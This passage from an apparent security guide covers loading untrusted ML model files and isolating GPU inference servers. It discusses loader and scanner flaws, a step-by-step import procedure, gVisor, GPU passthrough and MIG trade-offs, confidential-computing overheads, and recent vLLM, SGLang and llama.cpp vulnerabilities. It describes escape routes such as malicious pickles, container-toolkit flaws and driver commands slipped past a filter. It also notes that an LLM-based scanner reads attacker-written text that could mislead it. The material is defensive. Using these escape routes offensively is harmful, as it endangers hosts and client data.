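| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | `safe_mode=True` | 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | 3.9 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 (bypass of that fix) | `safe_mode=True` | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | After 3.10.0 |
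| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | `trust_remote_code=False` | Before 5.3.0, or a narrower range | 5.3.0 |
| Diffusers, three flaws from 2026 | `trust_remote_code=False` | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

The last row concerns Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) traces all three flaws to a check that ran at a different time from the loading it was supposed to protect. These settings are still worth using because they stop simple attacks and have few drawbacks, but an operator should load unfamiliar files as if the settings might fail.

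### What scanners miss

Scanners examine a file without loading it, which avoids this risk, but their verdicts are unreliable. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face by running them. The scanner ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Researchers have also published several ways to write or package a malicious file so that scanners miss it but the framework still loads it.

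ModelAudit, the scanner with the best detection rate, wrongly flagged 91 of the 252 benign models in PickleBall's collection, while PickleScan flagged 16. False alarms usually happen because scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it imports. An attacker can misuse `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object, but YOLO files also use it to rebuild the model.

Hugging Face's own labels also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files with a scan result on the site, which had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. An analyst who sees a third of files marked "caution" will probably start ignoring the label.

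DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, tracks how a file uses each function it imports. It simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the result looks like normal loading. On 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. This is much better than the older tools, though the test comes from DITTO's developers. The language model also reads text from the suspect file, which an attacker might write to mislead it.

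### Fetching a fixed copy

Since neither settings nor scanners are enough, an operator needs a procedure that still works when one of them fails. The operator pins the exact revision, records hashes, fetches the files through a separate host, scans them, loads them once in a disposable sandbox, exports the weights, compares outputs, signs the result and publishes it to an internal registry.

Suppose a law firm wants a model that ranks contract clauses by their relevance to a question. The publisher's repository contains a pickle checkpoint called `pytorch_model.bin`, a configuration, a tokenizer and `modeling_ranker.py`, whose 700 lines of Python define an architecture that the firm's inference engine doesn't support. It also contains `training_args.bin`, a pickle file of training settings. Kellas and colleagues saw such files alongside several modified language models.

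The firm first pins the model's revision by recording its commit identifier, a 40-character code for one exact state of the repository. On Hugging Face, the name `main` refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last. If someone records `main` instead, servers started on different days may run different files, and the firm may not notice for months.

Pinning one repository doesn't pin what its code downloads. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in Python, on the custom code from Hugging Face. Bandit raised 3,803 alerts about downloads that didn't specify a safe, fixed revision. The firm therefore searches `modeling_ranker.py` for download commands and pins or removes each one.

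The firm next records a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Hugging Face lists SHA-256 hashes for large files, and the firm computes its own for the small ones when they arrive. A mismatch usually means the download was interrupted, but someone may have altered the file. The firm deletes the copy and downloads it again, and treats a second mismatch as a security incident. A matching hash confirms only that the firm has the intended file, which may still be malicious.

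A separate download host then fetches the files. It can reach Hugging Face but holds no client data or production credentials, and it never opens the files with a machine-learning library. The firm compares the downloaded files with the list of files at the pinned commit. The step fails if there is an extra file, a missing file or a request to another repository.

The Diffusers flaws show why the firm should fetch everything once and check that copy. The library made two requests, and its trust check covered only the configuration from the first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, an attacker who controlled the repository could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between requests. A local copy removes that gap, but it doesn't make a vulnerable library safe, because another variant of the attack worked on local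 files.

### Scanning the files and reviewing the code

The firm moves the copy to its quarantine zone and runs two scanners that work differently. An alert counts as a failure, and so does a crash or a skipped file. In a test by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan completed its analysis of only 69.8% of 715 files. If the firm's script passes every file that raises no alert, it will also pass files that the scanner never opened.

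PickleScan flags a NumPy function in `pytorch_model.bin`. An analyst lists the file's instructions with `pickletools`, a Python module that displays them without running them, and sees that the function only rebuilds an array of constants. The analyst accepts the alert and records the reason. The firm deletes `training_args.bin` without examining it, because it isn't needed to serve the model.

Model scanners mainly check weights files, so a clean result is little evidence that `modeling_ranker.py` is safe. The firm must either review that file or refuse the model, and refusing is the better default. More than 98% of Hugging Face repositories contain no custom code of this kind, so the firm can often find an acceptable alternative with an architecture the engine already supports. The firm should certainly refuse if the code is compiled or deliberately hard to read, if it downloads more code,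 or if nobody on the staff can follow it.

The firm finds no other model that handles its contracts well, and 700 lines are few enough to read. Architecture code mostly does arithmetic on tensors. It rarely has a good reason to start programs, contact a network, open unrelated files or turn text into code, so the reviewer rejects the file if any of these remains unexplained. Automated tools offer limited help, since 78% of Bandit's findings in the custom code on Hugging Face were about `assert`, a usually harmless command that programmers use to check their assumptions.

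A larger repository would take longer to review, but the reviewer could start with the code that runs when the model loads. Siddiq and colleagues traced which files loading a model could reach and narrowed 128,487 Python files to 67,009. Such tracing can miss files because Python programs can decide what to import while running.

After approving the code, the firm copies it into its own code repository and adds the architecture to its engine. It also removes the reference to the publisher's file from `config.json`, so `trust_remote_code` can stay off. But the firm now has to maintain those 700 lines, and an engine update may break them.

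### Loading the checkpoint in a disposable sandbox

The firm now loads the checkpoint in a sandbox that has no network access or credentials and contains only the model and the necessary software. It uses current library versions and leaves the weights-only loader on. PyTorch stops with an error that names the NumPy function. Because the analyst has already checked how the file uses that function, the firm adds the function to the allowlist for this load only.

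Some checkpoints would need so many exceptions that the allowlist would become meaningless. An operator can load such a checkpoint in the sandbox without the allowlist, but must then assume that anything in the sandbox could be compromised. With or without the allowlist, the operator records system calls and compares them with the expected actions, as MOAT does. The load fails the test if the process tries to open a connection, start another program or read files outside its own folders.

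A model that loads without suspicious behaviour may still be malicious. Ali and Case's tool initially missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious in PickleBall's collection. Of these, 23 ran harmlessly, for example by only printing a message, and four contained Windows commands that did nothing on Linux. Another five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked, and the tool caught them once the packages were installed. The firm should therefore install every package the model requires and treat a crash as a failed test. It should also run the model on some inputs, because some malicious files act only during inference.

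### Exporting the weights and comparing outputs

Once the checkpoint is in memory, a short script can write its tensors and their names to a safetensors file. By default, the safetensors library raises an error when tensors share memory, so the export fails if the model uses one tensor in two places. The firm then has to save one copy and restore the link when it loads the file. A missing tensor is easier to overlook, because some libraries fill the gap with random numbers and print only a warning. The firm therefore compares the tensor names, shapes and total number of weights before and after the conversion.

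A malicious checkpoint could have taken over the export process, so the firm takes only the safetensors file and the test results out of the sandbox, deletes everything else and checks the new file in a fresh environment. An attacker who controlled the export could still have changed the weights, but could not have put executable instructions in the file.

The firm then checks that the converted model behaves like the original. While the original is still loaded, the firm runs it on 200 fixed pairs of questions and clauses, including very short and very long ones, and records the scores. It runs the converted model on the same pairs in the fresh sandbox. If *y* is the original score and *y′* the new one, the firm accepts the result when

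|*y′* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|

where *a* is a small fixed allowance and *r* is an allowance relative to the size of the score. With *a* = 0.00001 and *r* = 0.0001, a score of 8 may change by up to 0.00081, so 8.0005 passes and 8.002 fails.

Some tolerance is necessary because computers round results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The weights themselves should match exactly if the firm keeps the same number type. If the firm also wants to store them with fewer bits to save memory, it should do so later and test it separately, because the looser tolerance this requires could hide a conversion error.

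The pattern of errors often suggests the cause. If every score is wrong, a tensor may be missing or in the wrong place. If only long clauses fail, a setting for long texts has probably changed. A single test input might reveal neither problem. Kellas and colleagues had a similar concern about models that PickleBall loaded with placeholders, so they ran those models on larger datasets and got the same results as with ordinary loading.

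Matching outputs don't show that a model is safe, because conversion preserves any bad behaviour trained into the weights. The comparison also can't detect an attacker who controlled the first sandbox and altered both the weights and the recorded scores. The second risk is a good reason to keep the weights-only loader on even inside a sandbox.

### Signing and publishing the result

After the tests, the firm writes a manifest that lists the approved files and their hashes, the original commit identifier, the library versions, the scan and comparison results, and the reviewer's name. The firm signs the manifest with a private key, and production servers use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. The private key stays on a separate machine that never loads models, because an attacker whose malicious code reached the key could use it to sign a manifest approving that code.

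Before loading the model, each server checks the signature and the hash of every file, and confirms that the folder contains only files listed in the manifest. It refuses to start if any check fails. The check for extra files is easy to forget, but without it someone could add a Python file or an old pickle checkpoint without changing any approved file. The signature shows that the firm approved these files. Like a hash, it can't make a bad model safe, so its value depends on the tests the firm ran before approval.

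The firm publishes the signed files to its internal registry, a storage service that production servers can read from but not write to. Each version is permanent, and a correction gets a new version number. If a server tries to load a model by its Hugging Face name at start-up, or if the files under an existing version number change, someone has bypassed the procedure. The original pickle checkpoint stays in quarantine storage, where the firm can convert it again if it finds a mistake.

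The registry also needs a way to withdraw a model. When a new loader flaw becomes public, the firm can use the manifests to find the models it processed with an affected version and repeat those conversions. If the publisher releases a new revision of the ranker, the firm repeats all the steps. The reviewer can concentrate on the changed lines of Python, but the new weights need the full set of tests.

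## Choosing an isolation boundary for a model that needs a GPU

Converting a model to safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but a bug in the inference engine can still let an attacker take over the serving process. The isolation boundary determines what that attacker must break next to reach the host. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are a hardened container, a container with a user-space kernel, a virtual machine with its own GPU, and a dedicated machine. The engine must send commands to the GPU under all of these options, so an attacker can target the software that carries them.

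### Hardened containers

A hardened container is an ordinary container with as few permissions as possible. It runs without administrator rights, can't modify its own programs, and has a filter that blocks unneeded system calls. It still shares the host's kernel, including NVIDIA's driver.

Suppose the law firm serves its clause-ranking model from such a container, and a worker process needs GPU memory for the weights. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for the gVisor sandbox, describes how this request is handled. The worker opens `/dev/nvidiactl`, which controls the whole driver, and `/dev/nvidia0`, which represents the first GPU. A third file, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, is for managing memory shared by the processor and the GPU. The worker then makes an `ioctl` call, a system call that sends a device-specific command. The kernel passes the command to NVIDIA's driver, whose resource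 manager allocates the memory and returns a number that identifies it.

The worker next uses the driver to map some GPU memory into its address space. It can then exchange data with the GPU by reading and writing that memory, without a system call for each transfer. The commands that set up the work therefore pass through the kernel, but most of the data does not.

An attacker who controls the worker may be able to reach the host through a single flaw in the driver or in a part of the Linux kernel that the filter leaves exposed. In 2023, gVisor's developers noted that NVIDIA published driver flaws in moderately large batches every three or four months.

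### gVisor and the commands it forwards

gVisor, an open-source sandbox that began at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This user-space kernel, called the sentry, runs as an ordinary process. When the worker makes a system call, gVisor diverts it to the sentry, which does the work itself where it can. The sentry sometimes needs the host's kernel too, but a filter limits which calls it can make.

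An attacker must usually take over gVisor's sentry before exploiting an ordinary Linux flaw, and the flaw must be reachable through the few system calls the sentry is permitted to make. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives CVE-2022-0185, a Linux kernel flaw, as an example. The sentry handles the relevant system calls with its own code, and the filter blocks the calls an exploit would need even if the attacker controls the sentry.

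GPU commands are an exception, because the sentry doesn't reproduce the driver's work. A component called nvproxy forwards them to the driver on the host:

1. nvproxy looks up the command in its list for the installed driver version, and refuses it if it isn't there.
2. It copies the command's parameters, and any data they point to, from the worker's memory into the sentry's.
3. It replaces the worker's memory addresses and file references with the sentry's own, then sends the command to the host driver.
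4. It copies the results back to the worker.

The host driver runs the same code for a forwarded command as it would for a command from an ordinary container. nvproxy doesn't check whether the command is harmful, and it doesn't validate the buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly. An attacker inside gVisor can therefore trigger a bug in a forwarded command without compromising the sentry, but can't reach bugs in commands that nvproxy doesn't support, such as those for display features.

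The Linux filter around the sentry is coarser than nvproxy's list. One driver command, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, carries a second command number among its parameters. nvproxy can read that number and refuse the command, but the filter can't inspect parameters in memory. An attacker who has taken over the sentry could therefore use `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL` to send the driver commands that nvproxy would have refused.

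It is hard to estimate how much of the driver's risk the list removes. gVisor's developers wrote in 2023 that they couldn't work out how many flaws they could block by checking parameters, because NVIDIA disclosed too little about each one. Their current documentation tells users to install driver updates promptly, whether or not they use gVisor.

gVisor supports only the exact driver versions it lists, because NVIDIA may change the format of driver commands in any release. When NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix, gVisor may not support the new driver yet. A setting can force gVisor to treat the new driver as an older version, but gVisor's developers don't support this. The operator would have to keep the vulnerable driver, accept a weaker boundary or take the model offline. It makes sense to choose between these options in advance, and to run `runsc nvproxy list-supported-drivers` before every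 driver update.

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which describes gVisor on Google's managed container service, lists support for the T4, L4, A100, H100, H200, B200, GB200 and RTX PRO 6000. These include most NVIDIA data-centre cards that an operator would choose for a language model. The older V100 and P100 don't work and won't in future, because they need NVIDIA's proprietary driver. gVisor's developers expect consumer cards with the same designs as supported cards, such as the RTX 4090, to work, but don't officially support them.

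By default, nvproxy permits general computation and monitoring tools. An operator can also enable graphics and video functions, but this exposes more of the driver. Google supports only programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation. It does not support RDMA or IMEX, which let GPUs in different machines exchange data quickly, so gVisor suits a model that fits on one machine better than a model spread over several.

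### Virtual machines and dedicated machines

With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest, the system inside the virtual machine, and controls the GPU directly. When the firm's worker asks for GPU memory, the request goes to the guest's kernel and that driver. The host's kernel no longer runs NVIDIA's driver for that card.

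An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel through a driver flaw must still break the hypervisor, which includes the program that simulates the guest's devices other than the GPU, such as its disk and network card. The GPU is another possible route because it can read and write system memory. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts it to the guest's memory, so the attacker would need a flaw in the IOMMU or a mistake in how the host configures it.

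Passthrough also gives an attacker in the guest more control over the GPU. A process in a container can send only the commands that the driver accepts, but someone who controls the guest's kernel can replace the driver and send the GPU any command. The GPU's firmware then has to withstand those commands. Passthrough still seems worthwhile, because a driver bug no longer gives the attacker direct access to the host. The operator should reset the GPU before assigning it to another virtual machine.

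Ordinary virtual machines have good hardware support. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 595 list passthrough for cards from the T4 to the HGX B300, with hypervisors from Citrix, VMware, Red Hat and Microsoft. MicroVMs, which are virtual machines with few simulated devices so that they start quickly, vary much more:

- Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* describes how to use it with NVIDIA's tools. With the QEMU hypervisor, it accepts a GPU. For confidential workloads, Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* lists one GPU per group, or several on certain servers with linked GPUs.
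- Google Cloud's microVMs also use Kata Containers, but with a different hypervisor, and they don't support GPUs.
- Firecracker, a microVM program from Amazon, gained support for the PCI device standard in version 1.13. According to Firecracker's release notes, it uses PCI to present virtual devices, such as disks. That isn't GPU passthrough, so an operator shouldn't plan to run a GPU worker on it.

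An operator therefore has to check the hypervisor and how the cluster assigns GPUs, as well as the product name. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes a newer way to assign GPUs to virtual machines in Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers. The feature is still in alpha and off by default.

A dedicated machine runs the imported model and nothing else of value. GPU commands still pass through the host's kernel and driver, as they do in a container, so an attacker may need only one flaw to take over the whole machine. To reach anything else of value, the attacker must then break into another system over the network, such as the gateway, the model registry or the system that administers the servers. Much of this benefit is lost if the machine holds an administrator's password that works elsewhere.

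A dedicated physical machine is harder to recover after a compromise than a virtual one. The firm can delete a compromised virtual machine and create a new one in minutes. An attacker who controls a physical machine may have altered its firmware, and those changes can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Running a virtual machine on dedicated hardware avoids much of this problem but requires more administration.

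### The software that attaches the GPU

A container needs the GPU's device files and driver libraries inside it before it can use the GPU. On most systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them as the container starts, running on the host with administrator rights. Two flaws in the toolkit allowed a malicious container image (the package of files from which a container starts) to break out before any sandboxed program had run.

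CVE-2024-0132 let a crafted container image change what a file path referred to after the NVIDIA Container Toolkit checked the path and before the toolkit used it. The toolkit would then make the host's files available inside the container, which could lead to control of the host. NVIDIA changed how the toolkit handled paths in version 1.16.2, but that fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another under CVE-2025-23359.

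CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in one of the toolkit's helper programs, which ran with the host's privileges but accepted environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) from the container image. An attacker could set one of these variables in an image to make the helper load the attacker's own library. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the affected helper.

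Neither flaw involved the Linux kernel or the GPU driver, so an attacker could have taken over the host even if the operator had a strict system-call filter and an up-to-date kernel. The toolkit is therefore part of the isolation boundary and needs updates as urgently as the driver does.

Both attacks required control of the container image, which a safetensors file doesn't give. The law firm builds its own image and adds the weights as a read-only directory. Downloading a ready-made image with the model inside would give the model's publisher that control, which is a strong reason to take only the weights from outside and build everything else in-house.

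gVisor doesn't remove the toolkit from the boundary. Its documented set-up uses NVIDIA's container software to prepare the GPU container, and that preparation happens on the host. With a virtual machine, the operator can run the toolkit inside the guest, where a similar flaw would give the attacker only the guest.

### Sharing a GPU

A small model may leave most of a modern GPU idle, so operators often want to share one card between tenants, meaning customers or teams whose data must be kept separate.

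The simplest method is time-slicing, in which the GPU alternates between programs. The driver keeps each program's memory separate, and by default it stops one program from using objects that another has created. Google Cloud nonetheless advises against time-slicing for sandboxed containers, because it doesn't fully isolate their use of the GPU. According to gVisor's design document, gVisor doesn't aim to isolate GPU programs from each other beyond what the driver and hardware provide.

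Another method, Multi-Process Service, lets several programs use the GPU at once. It protects their memory from each other, but an error in one tenant's program can still disrupt the others. gVisor's developers were unsure whether a sandboxed container could safely have access to the service.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself into partitions, each with its own share of memory and computing capacity. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* describes an A100, H100, H200, B200 or GB200 as seven compute units and eight memory units, which an operator can group into partitions. On a 180-gigabyte B200, one memory unit is about 22 gigabytes. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so it fits in one unit with some room for intermediate results. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* gives a maximum of seven partitions for the B200 but only four for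 the RTX PRO 6000.

MIG separates tenants on the GPU but not in the driver. Two containers that use different partitions of one card still send commands to the same driver in the same kernel. An attacker who exploits that driver controls the host and can reach both tenants' data. The operator can reduce this risk by giving each partition to a separate virtual machine, but the host then needs NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. Combining MIG with gVisor may not work, because gVisor doesn't expose the device files that control MIG.

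The label "MIG" can also be misleading, because NVIDIA offers a mode in which several virtual machines share one partition by time-slicing. An operator who rents part of a GPU should ask whether other customers use the same partition.

#### Memory left by earlier jobs

GPU memory keeps its contents until something overwrites or clears it, so one job may be able to read what an earlier job left behind, even if the two run as separate processes. In 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such a flaw, which they called LeftoverLocals, on GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A program could read data that another had left in a small, fast memory area, and the researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. They didn't find the flaw on the NVIDIA cards they tested.

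A related problem occurs inside a single inference engine such as vLLM, which processes many users' requests together and reuses GPU memory between them. The users' data belongs to the same process, so the driver can't keep it separate. Only the engine's own code separates it, and an attacker who takes over the worker can read every request in progress. Customers who share an engine are therefore less isolated from each other than customers with separate engines on a time-sliced GPU.

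One tenant per GPU is warranted when a tenant can influence the software that runs there, for example by supplying a model, Python code or a container image. It is also sensible when a leak between tenants would break a contract or the law. Teams in one company that may see each other's data can usually share an engine. The law firm's lawyers could share one, unless the firm has to keep two client teams strictly separate.

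### What confidential computing protects

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host: the processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to the card, and the hardware also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a description of the software that started, which the customer can check before sending any data or keys.

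Confidential computing protects the workload from a potentially hostile host operator, unlike the sandboxes in the rest of this section, which protect the host from the model's software. If the law firm rents a server, confidential computing can stop the cloud provider's staff from reading client contracts. It is much less useful if the firm owns the server and trusts the people who run it.

A confidential virtual machine's encryption doesn't restrain an imported model, because the model has to read the contracts unencrypted to rank them. Malicious code in the same virtual machine can read them too, and can send them out if the network allows it. Attestation shows which software started, but a harmful model with the expected hash passes the check. The encryption also gives the host no extra protection, because the hypervisor between guest and host is present in an ordinary virtual machine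 too.

A Kubernetes administrator may still be able to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and work there with full rights, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and turns off the guest's functions for copying memory. An operator who wants protection from administrators therefore has to restrict the management tools as well as the hardware.

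For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. An operator therefore can't assign two of a server's eight GPUs to a confidential model and use the rest for ordinary work.

### Measured costs

Published measurements cover confidential computing far better than the simpler boundaries. There appears to be no good public measurement of a current language model under gVisor. gVisor's developers describe its overhead on GPU work as negligible but don't publish figures with the claim. The reasoning, given in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023), is that GPU programs make few system calls and communicate with the GPU mostly through shared memory, where gVisor adds no work.

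That argument is plausible for matrix multiplication but less convincing for the rest of a server's work, because gVisor handles the system calls for receiving requests, passing messages between processes and reading large files. Its developers also warn that downloading large models can exhaust the host's memory mappings and crash a program. An operator can fix this by raising the limit.

Google Cloud reports start times of under 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for its microVMs. Each microVM also uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory. These figures are small compared with the time and memory a language model needs, but they don't measure inference speed, and Google's microVMs don't accept GPUs.

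How much GPU passthrough slows a model is similarly unclear. Once a virtual machine has its GPU, the hypervisor plays little part in the calculation, so a single-GPU model should run at close to normal speed. Models on several GPUs could slow down more if the virtual machine hides the fastest connections between the cards. The studies of confidential inference don't measure the slowdown from the virtual machine itself, because they compare confidential virtual machines with ordinary ones.

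#### Confidential inference

The studies calculate overhead in different ways. The share of capacity that an operator loses is the drop in throughput divided by the normal throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) divides the drop by the confidential throughput instead, which gives a larger number. It reports a gap of 17.7% for Mistral-7B, whose throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, a 15% loss of capacity.

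| Study | Hardware and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Batches of 64 | About 26%, from token times |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, three models swapped in turn | 20-minute runs | About 31–41% |
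| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 32 requests at once | 2.8% and 3.6% |

The last four rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Each of the two results for eight GPUs is the median of a separate set of five runs. Losses on the same type of GPU range from almost nothing to more than a third, so the software and the model matter at least as much as the hardware.

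Asad and Grunseid traced much of the difference to the number of times the processor sends work to the GPU. Confidential mode increased the time for each submission by about 12 microseconds, from 3.45 to 15.7. In their test of vLLM with Qwen3.5-9B, the engine made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step. That is close to the increase they measured, 2.28 milliseconds, which took each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and reduced throughput by a third.

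The extra time per step is fixed, so it makes up a smaller share of the step's total time when each step serves more requests. An engine can also record a series of GPU operations, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and submit them together. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Production engines usually can't record the whole step, so 1.04 times is a best case.

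SGLang, another inference engine, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. Confidential mode made the engine wait for the copy, and GPU use fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss.

With several GPUs, the hardware must also encrypt the traffic between them. The performance loss depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging data. In one configuration that split part of the model across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. On eight GPUs, the loss was also about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long.

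Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of 1–3% therefore describes a well-tuned system with fairly long answers. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, though they also report the bad results in detail. Their single runs vary widely. For the same load on eight GPUs, two single runs showed losses of about 1% and 4.8%, while the median of five runs was 3.6%, so a difference of a percentage point or two between configurations in this study may be noise.

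Schambach and colleagues found that the time between tokens rose by 73.9% with one request at a time and by 35.2% with batches of 64. They also report a throughput overhead that falls from 62.8% to 35.0%, but don't state clearly what they divide by. A 35.2% rise in the time between tokens implies a throughput loss of about 26%, which is the figure in the table. They used short inputs and answers of 128 tokens each, so the results may not carry over to long documents.

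Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured copies to the GPU at 51.6 gigabytes a second in normal mode and between 3.5 and about 10 in different confidential tests. At those speeds, copying 50 gigabytes of weights to a GPU would take about one second in normal mode and 5 to 14 seconds in confidential mode. This hardly matters if the server loads a model once and keeps it for weeks.

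Confidential mode can slow a GPU considerably if the GPU switches between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this case with three models of seven or eight billion weights in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, and they attribute the gap mainly to encryption while loading models. With a 40-second deadline, about 70% of requests finished on time in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. An operator with several confidential models should keep them all loaded if there is enough GPU memory.

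Confidential mode can also reach its capacity limit at a lower load, which average losses may not show. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining throughput in confidential mode at 32 simultaneous requests, when it was handling 0.84 requests a second. In normal mode it reached 1.01 requests a second with 40 simultaneous requests. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for similar single-GPU systems as a starting point. That seems reasonable for planning, but untuned software could need more, and the firm should test its own model with its own documents before buying hardware.

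### Matching the boundary to the deployment

For most organisations that serve an imported model next to anything valuable, a virtual machine with its own GPU is the best default. It takes NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel, works with most data-centre cards, and is easy to replace after an incident. gVisor is a good second choice when virtual machines aren't available or can't accept the GPU, if the operator can keep the driver up to date. The law firm should use a virtual machine because, although it stores client contracts on other servers, it runs its document search on the same host as the model.

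| Deployment | Suitable boundary | GPU arrangement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only model, in-house image, nothing else of value on the host | Hardened container | Shared engine, or MIG partitions for separate teams | One kernel or driver flaw exposes the host |
| Publisher's code in use, and no virtual machine available | gVisor | One whole, supported GPU | Bugs in forwarded driver commands |
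| Other services or secrets on the same host | Virtual machine with passthrough | One GPU or more per virtual machine | Hypervisor, IOMMU and GPU firmware |
| Customers who supply their own models or images | One virtual machine per customer | No GPU shared between customers | The same, plus incomplete resets between customers |
| An escape would be exceptionally costly | Dedicated machine, preferably with a virtual machine on it | All GPUs for one tenant | Network services, administration and firmware |
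| Rented host whose operator must not read the data | Confidential virtual machine | Every GPU on the host in confidential mode | The model and its software can still read the data |

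## Reducing the privileges of the serving process

An isolation boundary makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over the inference engine to reach the host, but it doesn't protect what the operator has put inside. The attacker has everything the engine can use: users' questions and the model's answers, every file it can open, the credentials in its environment, its GPU and its network connections. The engine needs the questions and answers but can work without most of the rest. Removing the access it doesn't need usually takes little effort, so an operator should do it whichever boundary surrounds the engine.

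### What recent engine flaws gave an attacker

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw in vLLM's video processing. Anyone who could send vLLM a video URL could run commands on the server without logging in. The underlying memory error was in an image decoder that vLLM's video software uses. Red Hat rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and knew of no mitigation that met its standards, so operators had to update. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM 0.14.1 as the first fixed version.

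llama.cpp has an optional component called the RPC backend, which lets one machine pass calculations to others. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, anyone who could connect to its port could read and write the process's memory and run code there. The project fixed this in build b8492.

A flaw in SGLang let a model's publisher attack the server. When SGLang handled requests to rerank documents by relevance, it evaluated the model's chat template without restrictions. A malicious template could therefore run Python with the SGLang service's permissions, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. SGLang's maintainers hadn't responded when CERT/CC published its warning in April 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that a fix followed.

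More flaws of this kind are likely. By late October 2026, vuln.today's *Vllm* page listed 113 vulnerability reports for vLLM alone. Most of the latest flaws only let an attacker crash or overload the server, but one in the image loader, fixed in vLLM 0.32.0, could let an attacker run commands with vLLM's privileges on some machines.

The engine's own safety settings can't replace external restrictions. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) records that vLLM ran Python from a model's repository at start-up without checking whether the operator had allowed remote code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes a separate flaw in two model implementations that lasted from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0. Removing the engine's credentials and write access would have limited the damage in both cases.

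The inference engine projects leave most of the work of restricting privileges to operators. vLLM recommends least privilege for all components but doesn't list the permissions each one needs. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* tells users who can't isolate a model, or who must expose it to an untrusted network, to avoid the RPC backend and the project's own web server. *Sandbox*, in the mistral.rs documentation, is a little more specific and recommends a container or virtual machine, a dedicated low-privilege account and restricted egress for high-assurance deployments.

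### The account and its powers

Many container images run their program as root, Linux's administrator account. Root has fewer powers in a container than on the host, but an attacker who escapes the container as root is usually root on the host too. Running the program under an ordinary account removes that advantage and stops the attacker from changing system files inside the container. The engine doesn't need root to use the GPU, because NVIDIA's device files are normally open to every account.

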